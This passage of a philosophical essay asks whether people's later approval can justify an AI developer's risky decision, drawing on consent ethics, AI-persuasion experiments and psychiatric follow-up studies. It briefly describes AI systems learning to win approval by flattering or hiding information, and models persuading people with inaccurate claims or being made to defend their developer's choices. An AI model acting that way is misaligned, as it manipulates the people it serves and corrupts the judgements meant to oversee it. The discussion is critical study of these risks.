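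Harman seems right that being glad of a decision is usually some evidence that it was a good one, since people do regret many of their bad decisions. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people are glad of bad decisions too. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of survivors would be glad the developer went ahead if that was the better choice, and 85% would be glad if it was the worse one. Someone who initially gave a 50% chance that going ahead was better should raise it to only about 53% after learning that one survivor was glad. When gladness is such weak evidence, Howard's suspicion is much better practical advice than Harman's mild trust.

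The developer also has only a forecast of the survivor's report, and a forecast can't be better evidence than its basis. Sometimes that basis is independent of the developer's own opinion of the plan. Harman, for example, may know from long experience that she is always glad to have worked. Howard thinks that hearing parents can learn a lot from deaf adults about what their child will come to value, even if they can't imagine the child's life.

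Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, describes a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it reports an amazing new experience and is glad to have opened it, and they all seem to be living more fulfilling lives. You can rationally decide to open it without knowing what the experience is like. Harman warns that such reports can mislead when they come from attachment to the life a person happens to have, but she thinks we can often find this out by asking people what they base their judgement on. A father who says "I wouldn't be without her" is telling you about his love for his daughter, but if he says that looking after her has made him more patient and given him a purpose, you learn something about parenthood.

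Nobody has lived with transformative AI yet, so a forecast of 95% approval can't rest on reports from people who have. It presumably rests on the cures and wealth that the developer expects. The developer could cite those benefits directly instead of the forecast, and critics could then ask how likely they are and whether waiting would only postpone them.

### Could approval be what gives permission?

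A defender of the argument might say that later approval is more than a sign that the developer chose well. It might be what makes the choice permissible, as a patient's signature makes an operation permissible. The objection that the unconscious patient's wish to live already justifies her transfusion applies here too. Enoch sets it out in steps as the *Transitivity Argument*:

1. The blood transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
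2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

Enoch accepts everything up to step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares consent to a chemical property such as solubility in water. Several physical structures might make a substance soluble. If any of them would have the same effect in a living body, solubility explains that effect better than any one structure does. Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead whichever of these is her reason, then what matters is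 that she would consent, so her consent does help to justify treating her.

The developer could borrow this reply. Some people will approve because of the cures and others because they enjoy the leisure, and perhaps all that matters is that they approve. But Enoch says his reply only makes a defence of hypothetical consent possible. The defender still has to explain why the person's attitude should matter, whatever the reasons for it.

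For patients, Enoch explains this by appealing to the commitments they already have. He compares two unconscious people who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist, whose religion forbids it and is central to who she is. The other is terrified of needles and would rather not have the fear. He thinks it is much more troubling to give the transfusion to the Christian Scientist, because it would go against the core of her self.

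Enoch concludes that the patients' feelings afterwards can't explain the difference. Even if the Christian Scientist would later be perfectly happy to have had the transfusion, giving it to her would still be more troubling than giving it to the man who fears needles. If this is right, it counts against the view that later approval creates permission. The difference between Enoch's cases depends on what the patient cares about at the time. Someone who will be born in 2050 doesn't care about anything yet, and a four-year-old has few settled commitments for a developer to respect.

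There may be exceptions in which a future attitude is itself the reason for acting. Howard gives the example of deciding to sing on a karaoke night because you will be glad if you do and sorry if you don't. That seems reasonable enough, but you would be risking only your own embarrassment.

### Different people in each future

Howard's test requires the same person to be glad in one future and sorry in the other, but among people not yet born there may be no one who exists in both.

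In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) points out how easily our choices affect who exists. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed, though they might have had another child. Any policy that changes the details of daily life changes when people conceive and, in time, whom they marry. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thinks it plausible that, after a century or two, nobody in a society would have existed if it had chosen a different policy.

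Advanced AI would presumably have effects at least as large. Whether the developer goes ahead or waits, most people born long afterwards would owe their existence to that choice. If their lives are good, they can be glad the developer made it. But none of them can say that the other choice would have been worse for them in the ordinary sense, because they would not have existed.

This makes approval too easy to get. In Parfit's case *Depletion*, a community uses up its resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then, for many centuries, much worse than it would have been if the community had conserved them. The people in those later centuries have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had chosen conservation. Parfit says they would not regret what their ancestors did if they knew the facts. An AI developer could likewise leave behind a drab and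 unequal world, and the people in it might still prefer that the developer had gone ahead, since otherwise they would not exist.

Parfit considers the objection that such choices violate later people's rights, and replies with a true story. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. His mother had been fourteen when she had him, and their early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and resented the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never been born. If we said that his mother had wronged him because every child has a right to a good start in life, he could answer that he waived the right. Parfit compares this to accepting a marriage proposal, which doesn't violate the proposer's right to privacy because the proposer is glad of the answer and so waives the right.

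This is about the best support the developer could hope for. The man's attitude long after the act does seem to remove the objection that it wronged him, but only that objection. Parfit still thinks the mother should have waited, because she could have given a different child a better start. He proposes that, when equally many people would live under either choice, the worse outcome is the one in which people have worse lives. The man's gladness doesn't affect that comparison. Parfit also notes that we can't assume everyone would waive their rights as the man did, so some complaints may remain.

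The comparison can also favour the developer. If lives after a successful AI transition would be far better than lives after a long delay, that is a reason to go ahead, even if both groups would be equally content. But Parfit's principle covers only choices that leave the number of people the same. He admits that we need a wider theory for choices that change the number, such as a choice that may cause extinction.

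Other kinds of consent don't solve the problem. Gunderson argues that hypothetical consent makes sense for a patient whose values we know, but not for someone who has no values yet. If we ask instead what she would agree to once she exists, we are again predicting her later approval. Proxy consent, in which one person decides for another, similarly works only when the proxy knows what the patient would have wanted. Otherwise, the proxy is judging the patient's interests.

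Gunderson also doubts that we can presume consent to things that everyone supposedly wants. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas has pointed out that even a better memory could be bad for someone with things to forget. New technologies will also shape what future people value, in ways we can't foresee. Gunderson suggests that we should act so that future people, whoever they are, will be able to reason about right and wrong and act on their conclusions. This standard doesn't depend on their preferences.

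A developer could use this standard to compare going ahead with waiting, because it doesn't depend on which people are born. It counts against extinction, and against a world in which people are comfortable but AI systems make all the important decisions. It helps much less in deciding whether to wait two years or ten.

### The four-year-old in both futures

This difficulty mostly doesn't arise for the four-year-old in the running example. She exists whether the developer goes ahead or waits, so the choice can make her life better or worse for her, and Howard's test applies to her. But by the time she is forty she may have children, and they would be different children in the two futures. When she says she is glad the developer went ahead, she may mean, like the fourteen-year-old's older self, that she is glad to have her son.

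Suppose the developer goes ahead, the AI turns out well, and at twenty-four she approves. To pass Howard's test, the developer also has to show that she would reasonably have regretted it if the developer had waited. For a healthy child, this is hard to believe. At twenty-four she would have friends, plans and perhaps a partner, as young people do now. She might be sorry that some medicines had arrived later than they could have, but she wouldn't know whether the AI would have produced them or killed her at the age of four. She could regret only that nobody had taken a gamble with a 10% chance of killing her, and she seems at least as likely to be glad. If 95% of such people would approve of waiting, the two forecasts of approval are equal, and the developer has to argue from the risks and benefits themselves.

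Waiting could also turn out badly. A less careful company might build the same system a year later, or a pandemic might strike that the AI could have stopped. If the developer had good evidence that something like this would happen, it could reasonably predict that the girl would regret the delay, and its case for going ahead would be much stronger.

The answer may also differ from one child to the next. Suppose the girl has a painful inherited disease that the AI would probably cure. At twenty-four, after another twenty years of pain, she might well say, reasonably, that she would rather have taken the 10% risk. The bypass patient ran a similar risk, but his surgeon could operate on him without endangering anyone else on the ward. The developer can't expose this girl to the risk without also exposing the other 999 four-year-olds in the town.

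## Checking whether the act would produce the approval

A forecast that the four-year-old will approve at twenty-four could be accurate and still do little to justify the developer's decision. If the developer goes ahead, the child will grow up with the systems whose creation she is judging. They may teach her at school, summarise the news for her and answer her questions about what happened in 2026. If they also lead her to approve, the developer will be using an effect of its decision to defend that decision.

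### Rawls's patient

The philosopher John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist considering a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient drop one philosophical belief and adopt another. The patient may later sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought that this later endorsement had no bearing on whether the psychiatrist may treat her.

Howard shows why the psychiatrist's defence seems circular. The psychiatrist says that the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it, but the only reason he can give for her gladness is that he will have treated her. That explains her gladness, but it doesn't help to show that he may treat her. A rival who wanted to push her towards the opposite belief could defend himself in the same words.

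But Howard thinks Rawls rejects later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, including our circumstances, our relationships and our bodies. Parents shape their children's values all the time without asking them, and most people think education should shape values too. Howard thinks it matters how the treatment leads to the approval. The approval adds very little if the treatment simply implants it, but it counts for more if the patient develops new values over the years as a result of the treatment and can defend them with reasons that don't mention it. For example, the girl who hated the piano at eight may be able to explain at thirty what is good about music, even to someone who never had a lesson.

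This seems right about values, but the act needs a defence too. Rawls's patient might argue well for her new belief and still have no argument for giving people shocks to make them hold it. Similarly, someone in 2080 might have excellent reasons to value a life of leisure that AI made possible, but those need not be reasons for having taken a 10% risk of killing everyone.

### The clown's broken legs

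The writer A. J. Liebling told a supposedly true story about one of the last of the Fratellinis, a family of circus clowns. As an old man, the clown explained on Paris television why good young clowns had become scarce. He said that when he was a child, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, but that some people now disapproved of this.

Howard imagines how the father might have reasoned beforehand. The father loves being a clown, is glad that his own father broke his legs, and predicts that his son will be glad too. The prediction is well founded and comes true, but hardly anyone would conclude that he was allowed to break his son's legs.

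We could say that the son's life was worse than it would have been with sound legs, but he and his father would both disagree. Howard wants an objection that the father can't answer by defending circus life. She finds it in Jon Elster's account of *adaptive preferences*, which people form when they lose some of their options and, without noticing, come to prefer one that remains. Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Other philosophers define adaptive preferences by the oppressive conditions in which people form them, or by how bad the preferred things are. Elster looks only at how the preference came about, so we can use his account without deciding whether a clown's life is bad.

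The father has to admit that breaking the boy's legs will take away most of his possible careers, since he is doing it to make the boy become a clown rather than choose for himself. He may think the sacrifice worthwhile. But the boy will have a strong motive to convince himself that he never wanted anything else. When he blesses his father in old age, he may be recognising the value of clowning, or he may have made his peace with the only life he could have. The father can't tell in advance which it will be, and the son may not know either. Making peace with an injury doesn't justify it, so the father can't rely on the blessing to justify what he did.

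Howard thinks the mother of Stevie, the deaf baby, is in a better position. She can reasonably believe that a deaf man has the same variety of worthwhile lives open to him, and that many of the obstacles he meets will come from how other people treat deafness. Elster's objection applies only if the choice shrinks the person's options. Even then it can't always be decisive, because every upbringing closes something off. A girl who spends her childhood at the piano will probably never be an Olympic gymnast, but she can still give up music and become a vet.

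AI would give many people more options, as a developer would say. A woman cured of a painful disease can do much that she couldn't do before. But some options might disappear. If AI systems do nearly all skilled work by 2050, a young woman can't become a surgeon whom patients need. She may say that the job never appealed to her, and perhaps it wouldn't have even if it had been available, but her opinion would be more convincing if she could still choose it.

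### Brainwashing and upbringing

Chwang discusses a similar problem about consent. A mad scientist who brainwashes passers-by into consenting to what he has done to them is obviously cheating. Members of a cult may impose strict rules on their children and also teach them the beliefs that make the rules seem right, so the children will probably consent later. Ordinary parents do something similar. A mother who insists on piano practice usually also teaches her daughter to love music. Chwang thinks normal child-rearing is legitimate, so he has to explain how it differs from brainwashing.

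Chwang can give more weight to the opinion the passers-by held before the scientist brainwashed them than to the one they held afterwards. This doesn't help with the cult's children, who grew up with their beliefs and had no earlier opinion. For them, he looks at how the act led to the consent. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses the person's own reasoning, whereas a man whom an officer pulls back from an unsafe bridge still uses his own judgement to decide whether he minds.

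Chwang admits that he leaves "nebulous" which causal relations are acceptable, and says that anyone who defends consent will eventually have to work this out. The question matters most for cases between the mad scientist and the officer. The cult's children may reason very well from premises they have never had a chance to doubt. A student may think carefully about forty true statements in favour of the developer's decision, but not about the arguments against it, because her tutor never mentioned them. She would reach her approval through her own reasoning, but someone else would have chosen everything she reasoned about.

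Many adults alive today already have opinions about the risks of AI, so they resemble the passers-by. If a developer's own products talked them out of their objections, the developer could hardly cite their new opinions in its defence. The four-year-old has no opinion yet, and is more like a child growing up in a cult or in an ordinary family. Which she resembles depends on what her teachers, human or artificial, allow her to question.

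A defender of the developer could reply that every generation learns to judge its institutions from those same institutions. Most people learned their country's history in government-run schools, and we don't conclude that they can never sincerely approve of their country. This is a good reply, because people do manage to criticise the countries that educated them, usually with the help of foreign books, rival parties, disobedient teachers and grandparents who remember things differently. But the reply works only if those sources survive, and a few companies' AI systems might replace many of them at once.

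### Which of a person's preferences should count?

Computer scientists meet the same difficulty when they try to build AI systems that do what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets it out formally. It starts with a standard model, the *Markov decision process*, in which a system in some state takes an action that may change the state, and a reward function scores the step. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

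The standard model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates a step. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Over *H* steps, the total score is

Σ *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

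Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state at step *t*, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use for scoring. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob would score being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it at +100. If doing nothing scores zero and the system shows him theories at three steps in a row, the totals are:

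| Who scores the three steps | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is when each step begins | −100 + 100 + 100 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 | 300 |

The bottom row corresponds to the appeal to later approval. Carroll and colleagues see some merit in it, because people often refine their judgement over time. But they think it gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, since it ignores what they originally wanted. Under this rule, the system gains by manipulating Bob even if it has only one step.

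They also suggest that the usual way of training chatbots resembles this rule. Human raters compare a model's answers after reading them, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. Without special precautions, a model may learn to win raters' approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Using the preferences a person starts with also has problems. A therapy chatbot that stuck to a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have questioned. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, a system using this rule would act to keep him one. And people born in 2050 have no initial preferences to consult.

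A third possibility is to use the preferences people would have had without the system. The question is then how people would judge the developer's decision if their values had developed in a world where the developer waited. This rules out approval that exists only because the system shaped people's values, but it also ignores any real improvement the system made to those values.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is far too cautious. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every θ the person could reach. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

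They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence we would welcome. If −100 is a girl's opinion of a piano lesson when she is eight and +100 is her opinion at thirty, the table above doesn't change. The numbers don't show whether the change in her opinion came from learning or from manipulation, so the model doesn't fill the gap Chwang left. It does show that "maximise later approval" is a dangerous instruction for anything that can influence the people who will approve.

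### How far AI systems can change minds

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

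The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the selected and professional groups. The table gives the average shift that each group caused, compared with the control group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
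| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment, while the other leads pool three experiments.)

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI system raised donations by about 21 pence on average, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

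The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI systems write short messages at human speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. With these limits, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without them.

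This raises a problem for Chwang's criterion. Participants who changed their minds after reading 37 claims presumably reasoned for themselves, at least in part. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. So people can reason for themselves and still have no good defence against being misled by whoever supplies the facts. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies behind the systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Most obviously, an AI developer could have its models defend its own past decisions.

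However, the experiments don't show that AI systems can change people's values. Someone might move ten points on a policy because she has learned, or thinks she has learned, a new fact about it, while caring about all the same things as before. The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the effect of talking to an AI system had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. (The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, as they had the main experiments.)

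*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found slower fading over a shorter period. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, come closer to the question. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change the rating, and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. In the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating of acts they had first judged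 harshly fell from 7.5 to 6.8. Among the 26 who had also judged some acts leniently, the average for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.7.

These changes lasted, but the design makes them hard to interpret. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. The average for the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed, but that doesn't rule out drift, because it started near the middle, at about 5.6, where falls in high ratings and rises in low ones can cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Even so, a shift of a point or so over two weeks in how people judge a manager's favouritism is far less than acquiring a new set of values over a childhood.

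Changing what people say also may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points, but that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. So a survivor might still sue the developer even after an AI system had persuaded them to call the decision justified.

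The people who judge the developer in 2050 may have talked to AI systems every day since childhood. We can't tell from research on single conversations whether the effects of thousands would build up or cancel out, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions still to study. *Talk2AI* (2026), which collects conversations with the same people over several sessions, is a step towards an answer. For now, the evidence supports the fairly modest claim that AI systems can noticeably shift people's stated opinions without those people being able to tell good information from bad.

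### When the judges are AI systems

The later judges might be AI systems that outlived humanity and approved of the decision that created them. A developer might then try to count their approval even in the 10% of cases where everybody dies. But the developer would have trained these systems, so it could have given them that attitude directly, much as Rawls's psychiatrist gives his patient a belief. Even if they reached their approval by careful and independent reasoning, they would be approving on their own behalf and couldn't give up the complaint of a four-year-old whom the same decision killed.

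### Signs of tainted approval

Even without a complete theory of which influences are legitimate, we can look for circumstances that make approval suspect. The cult's children, for example, have no access to criticism. In the AI case, the question is whether people can find the best arguments against the developer's decision somewhere the developer doesn't control. Being able to argue with the developer's own chatbot isn't enough, given how poorly Hackenburg's participants spotted false claims. A 95% approval rate would mean much more if the developer's critics taught in schools, published widely and ran AI systems of their own.

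The clown had no realistic alternative by the time he blessed his father. People who can't imagine how they would eat, work or get medical care without advanced AI may be in a similar position, and condemning the decision would mean rejecting the only way of life they know. Asking people who could live reasonably well without the technology would help. If they approve too, it is less likely that the others have merely adapted.

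A judge may also depend on the thing she is judging. Imagine a woman in 2060 whose income, medicine and closest companion all come from the developer's systems. She may fear losing them, or find it painful to think badly of something she relies on every day. She could still be right that the developer made a good decision, but she would have a motive to say so even if it had made a terrible one.

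A developer can check for all of this before it acts, because these are features of the world it plans to create. If it imagines success as a world where its own systems teach, treat and employ most people, it can safely predict that those people will approve, but it should give that prediction very little weight because the systems would help produce the approval.

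## Comparing predicted gratitude with what people later said

Doctors have been making predictions like the developer's for decades, and researchers have checked some of them. Psychiatrists detain people who insist that they don't need to be in hospital, and emergency teams enrol unconscious patients in experiments. In both settings, researchers can later ask the patients what they think. We can learn from their answers how often such predictions come true and how much the results depend on the people who never reply, but not whether gratitude gives anyone permission to act.

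### The "thank you" theory

In 1975, the American psychiatrist Alan Stone gave this prediction its best-known name, the "thank you" theory of paternalistic intervention. According to the theory, doctors may override a patient's refusal only if she lacks the capacity to decide and the treatment is likely to help her. If she then recovers her capacity, she should be ready to thank them.

Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, describe Stone's theory as a limit on doctors' power. Doctors should detain people only in situations, and in ways, that the patient might later agree with or be grateful for. Dworkin's remark about parents also described a limit on their power, but people have read both ideas as permission to use that power. In Stone's theory, however, the main justification for detention is the patient's incapacity and the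 likely benefit, and the patient's later thanks are mainly a sign that the doctor judged both correctly.

### Patients who changed their minds

Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested the prediction at two psychiatric hospitals, one in Pennsylvania and one in Virginia. They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission, of whom 293 had come voluntarily and 140 had not. One question was "Do you believe that you need to be in a hospital?" About a month after the patients went home, the researchers interviewed some 270 of them again.

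Of the 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need to be there, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed to be. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they did need to be there changed their minds. So most patients who changed their minds moved towards the doctors' view, as Stone would have expected.

But many of the people who denied needing hospital had gone in voluntarily, perhaps to please their families. Among the committed patients who denied needing it, 61% still denied it at the second interview. A doctor who had told each of these patients "you'll see that you needed this" would have been wrong about most of them.

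Gratitude was even rarer. At the second interview, patients reported as much coercion as they had at the first, thought the process no fairer, and felt no better about having gone through it. This counts against the suspicion that patients were simply in a better mood by then and rated everything more kindly. Gardner and colleagues also doubted the name of Stone's theory, because they saw little sign that coerced patients were grateful, even among those who now thought they had needed treatment. They suspect that most people are like this, and can come out of an ordeal wiser or healthier without feeling grateful to whoever forced them into it.

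The same gap appears in South Africa. According to *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of the patients at two hospitals recognised by discharge that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third were pleased about it.

Gardner and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alan Wertheimer to interpret their results. Wertheimer thought that if a reasonable number of patients later approve, this may show that doctors were right not to give too much weight to the earlier refusals. He didn't think that later approval cancels a refusal. On this view, the approval is evidence about how well patients were judging when they refused, much as Harman treats gladness as evidence about a decision. A patient's later approval doesn't change the fact that someone coerced her.

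### Was it right to admit you?

A person can think that she needed treatment and also that nobody should have forced it on her. In *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (2010), Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues came closer to measuring whether patients endorsed their admission by asking, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right).

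This much larger study covered involuntary patients in eleven European countries. The researchers interviewed 2,326 people within a week of admission, and 1,497 of them answered this question three months later. By then, 63% gave a rating above 5, up from 55% at one month. Another 11% chose 5, and about 27% thought the admission more wrong than right. Nearly a quarter gave it 10, and 13% gave it 0.

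The results varied widely by country. At three months, 86% of the Italian patients thought that their admission had been right, compared with 54% of the English and 46% of the Swedish. Priebe and colleagues could not explain the differences by the patients' age, sex, diagnosis or symptoms. They noticed that patients tended to be more satisfied in countries whose laws protect them best, for instance by requiring a court decision. Germany met all seven of the protective criteria they listed and England only one. But Sweden met five despite its low approval rate, and the researchers regard the comparison as speculative. They add that clinical practice varies, and that people in some countries may simply give higher ratings.

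A linked study in 22 English hospitals followed patients for a year. It included people detained on arrival and voluntary patients detained within a week. Of the 396 interviewed after a year, only 40% thought their detention had been justified. In 20 of these hospitals, the figure had been 45% at one month and 50% at three months. The groups who answered each time were not identical, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds, but there is no sign that approval grew steadily as patients recovered. Those who had been happier with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of their detention a year later. The severity of their symptoms at admission made no clear difference.

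How doctors treat people after detaining them also affects whether those people later approve of their admission. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which used data from ten European countries and probably many of the same patients, compared people who had been medicated by force with people who had not. At three months, 57.7% of the first group and 64.6% of the second approved of their admission. Most people who had been medicated by force still approved, but the question was about the admission, and someone might approve of that and still resent the forced medication.

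### Asking only those who recovered

Stone's theory predicts thanks from patients who regain the capacity to decide, and most of these studies did not check who had regained it. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London did. They began with 115 patients who lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment when they were admitted, and spoke to 94 of them again at discharge or after a month, whichever came sooner. They also asked whether the doctors had made the right decisions on the patients' behalf:

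| Capacity at the second interview | Patients | Answered | Said the decisions were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regained | 35 | 35 | 29 (83%) |
| Not regained | 59 | 49 | 20 (41%) |
| All | 94 | 84 | 49 (58%) |

The 83% figure is about the best result for the "thank you" theory in this research. Some of the 35 patients had entered hospital informally, but the 21 whom doctors had detained gave much the same answers.

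Whether 83% or 58% is the right figure depends on what we want to know. If we want to know what patients think once they are competent to judge, it makes sense to leave out those who are still confused, just as we wouldn't accept their consent to an operation. But the treatment was supposed to restore capacity, so leaving out the patients who hadn't regained it also leaves out most of those for whom the treatment hadn't yet worked. A doctor deciding whether to treat the next patient doesn't know whether she will regain capacity, and so can't assume the 83% figure applies to her.

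The patients' answers may also depend on who is listening. *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users' and carers' experiences of assessment* reports that some patients came to appreciate their admission because they felt safe or got help they needed, but that others went along with it to avoid conflict or further coercion. In the ten-country data, about 11% of those who answered at three months were still in hospital, and they might have thought that approving of their admission would help them get out. The patients whom Gardner and colleagues interviewed again were at home, and the interviewer had assured them that nobody at the hospital would learn what they said.

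Nyttingnes and colleagues collected 291 studies, from 1991 to 2025, in which patients described coercion in their own words. At least one patient reported a negative experience in 279 of them, and at least one reported a positive experience in 167. A single unhappy patient among thirty would put a study in the first group, so Nyttingnes and colleagues warn against reading the counts as shares of patients. The review is better evidence that people who later approve of coercion and people who never do can both be found in many studies.

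### Dax Cowart

In 1973 a propane gas explosion in East Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned about 65% of Cowart's body. He lost his eyes, his nose, his fingers and much of his hearing. The treatment was extremely painful, and he asked his doctors to stop and let him die, but his mother consented to it. Winslade writes in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that physicians disregarded his pleas on the grounds that he was incompetent, although a film made the following year showed him arguing his case calmly and rationally. A psychiatrist had also judged him able to make the decision.

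Cowart tried several times to kill himself. He then earned a law degree, opened a practice and married. He said he was glad to be alive, but CU Anschutz's *Dax Cowart died* recounts that he maintained to the end of his life that he should have been allowed to refuse the treatment and die. He died of cancer in 2019, at 71.

The traveller who is glad that thugs made her miss a doomed flight was saved by accident, and the daughter whose father gambled her college fund was lucky. Cowart's doctors, however, were trying to save his life and succeeded, and he came to value the life they saved. We would therefore expect him, more than the other two, to say that his doctors were right. Yet for more than forty years he maintained that he was glad to be alive but did not endorse what they had done, and he travelled the country to explain the difference.

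A survey would count him as a success for the "thank you" theory if the question were "Are you glad to be alive?" and as a failure if it were "Were the doctors right to treat you?" Either result could come from an accurate report of what he said.

Cowart never came to approve of his treatment, so his later approval can't justify it. Someone could still reasonably argue that he was wrong, and that a doctor can't stand by while a man in agony throws away decades of good life. That argument defends the doctors by the value of the life they saved, against the patient's considered judgement.

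Cowart is one man, and he is famous partly because his view is striking, so we can't infer from his case how many burn patients feel as he did. But it does show that even when others correctly predict that a person will value his future, his objection may not change.

### People who never answered

If some people can't be found, we can work out how much their answers could matter by calculating the approval rate twice, first as if all of them had objected and then as if all of them had approved. The true rate must lie between the two results.

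In the eleven-country study, about 943 of the 1,497 people followed up (63%) approved. The researchers had interviewed 2,326 people at the start, so the follow-up is missing 829 of them. The approval rate among all 2,326 would be 41% if all 829 objected (943 ÷ 2,326) and 76% if they all approved ((943 + 829) ÷ 2,326).

The 2,326 were themselves only half of those who were eligible. The researchers had identified 4,651 involuntary patients. Of these, 728 had absconded or left before anyone could speak to them, 771 were too unwell, and 826 refused. The table shows what happens when these people are included too. (The numbers of approvals in the European and English studies are calculated from rounded percentages, and the 104 in the first row is an estimate.)

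| People we want to know about | Approval among those who answered | If every missing person objected | If every missing person approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 104 American patients who first denied needing hospital | 52% | 32% | 70% |
| 2,326 European patients interviewed at the start | 63% | 41% | 76% |
| All 4,651 eligible European patients | 63% | 20% | 88% |
| 778 English patients interviewed at the start | 40% | 20% | 69% |
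| All 1,570 eligible English patients | 40% | 10% | 85% |

The gap between the last two columns equals the share of people who are missing, whatever the others said. Among the eligible European patients, 68% are missing, so the range is 68 points wide. It would be just as wide if 95% of those who answered had approved.

The extremes are very unlikely. Gardner and colleagues found that the patients they lost from the study resembled those who remained in age, sex, diagnosis and, most usefully, in how much coercion they had reported and whether they had thought they needed hospital. They lost patients mainly because they had trouble finding them, especially in rural Virginia. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the missing patients would have answered in roughly the same way, but there are also reasons to expect a difference. Patients who are furious with the hospital may not want to talk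 to a researcher introduced by its staff. In the English study, the researchers thought that their 40% might have been even lower if they had reached everyone.

### Asking after the emergency

A patient who can't say anything is a closer match for the four-year-old than a psychiatric patient, who can usually say no even if doctors overrule her. Someone who has just had a stroke or a cardiac arrest may need treatment within minutes, so researchers comparing treatments can't wait until she is well enough to consent. Many therefore use *deferred consent*, which means enrolling her first and asking her, or a relative if she still can't decide, as soon as possible afterwards. *How experience makes a difference* traces the procedure to Norman Fost and John Robertson, who described it in 1980.

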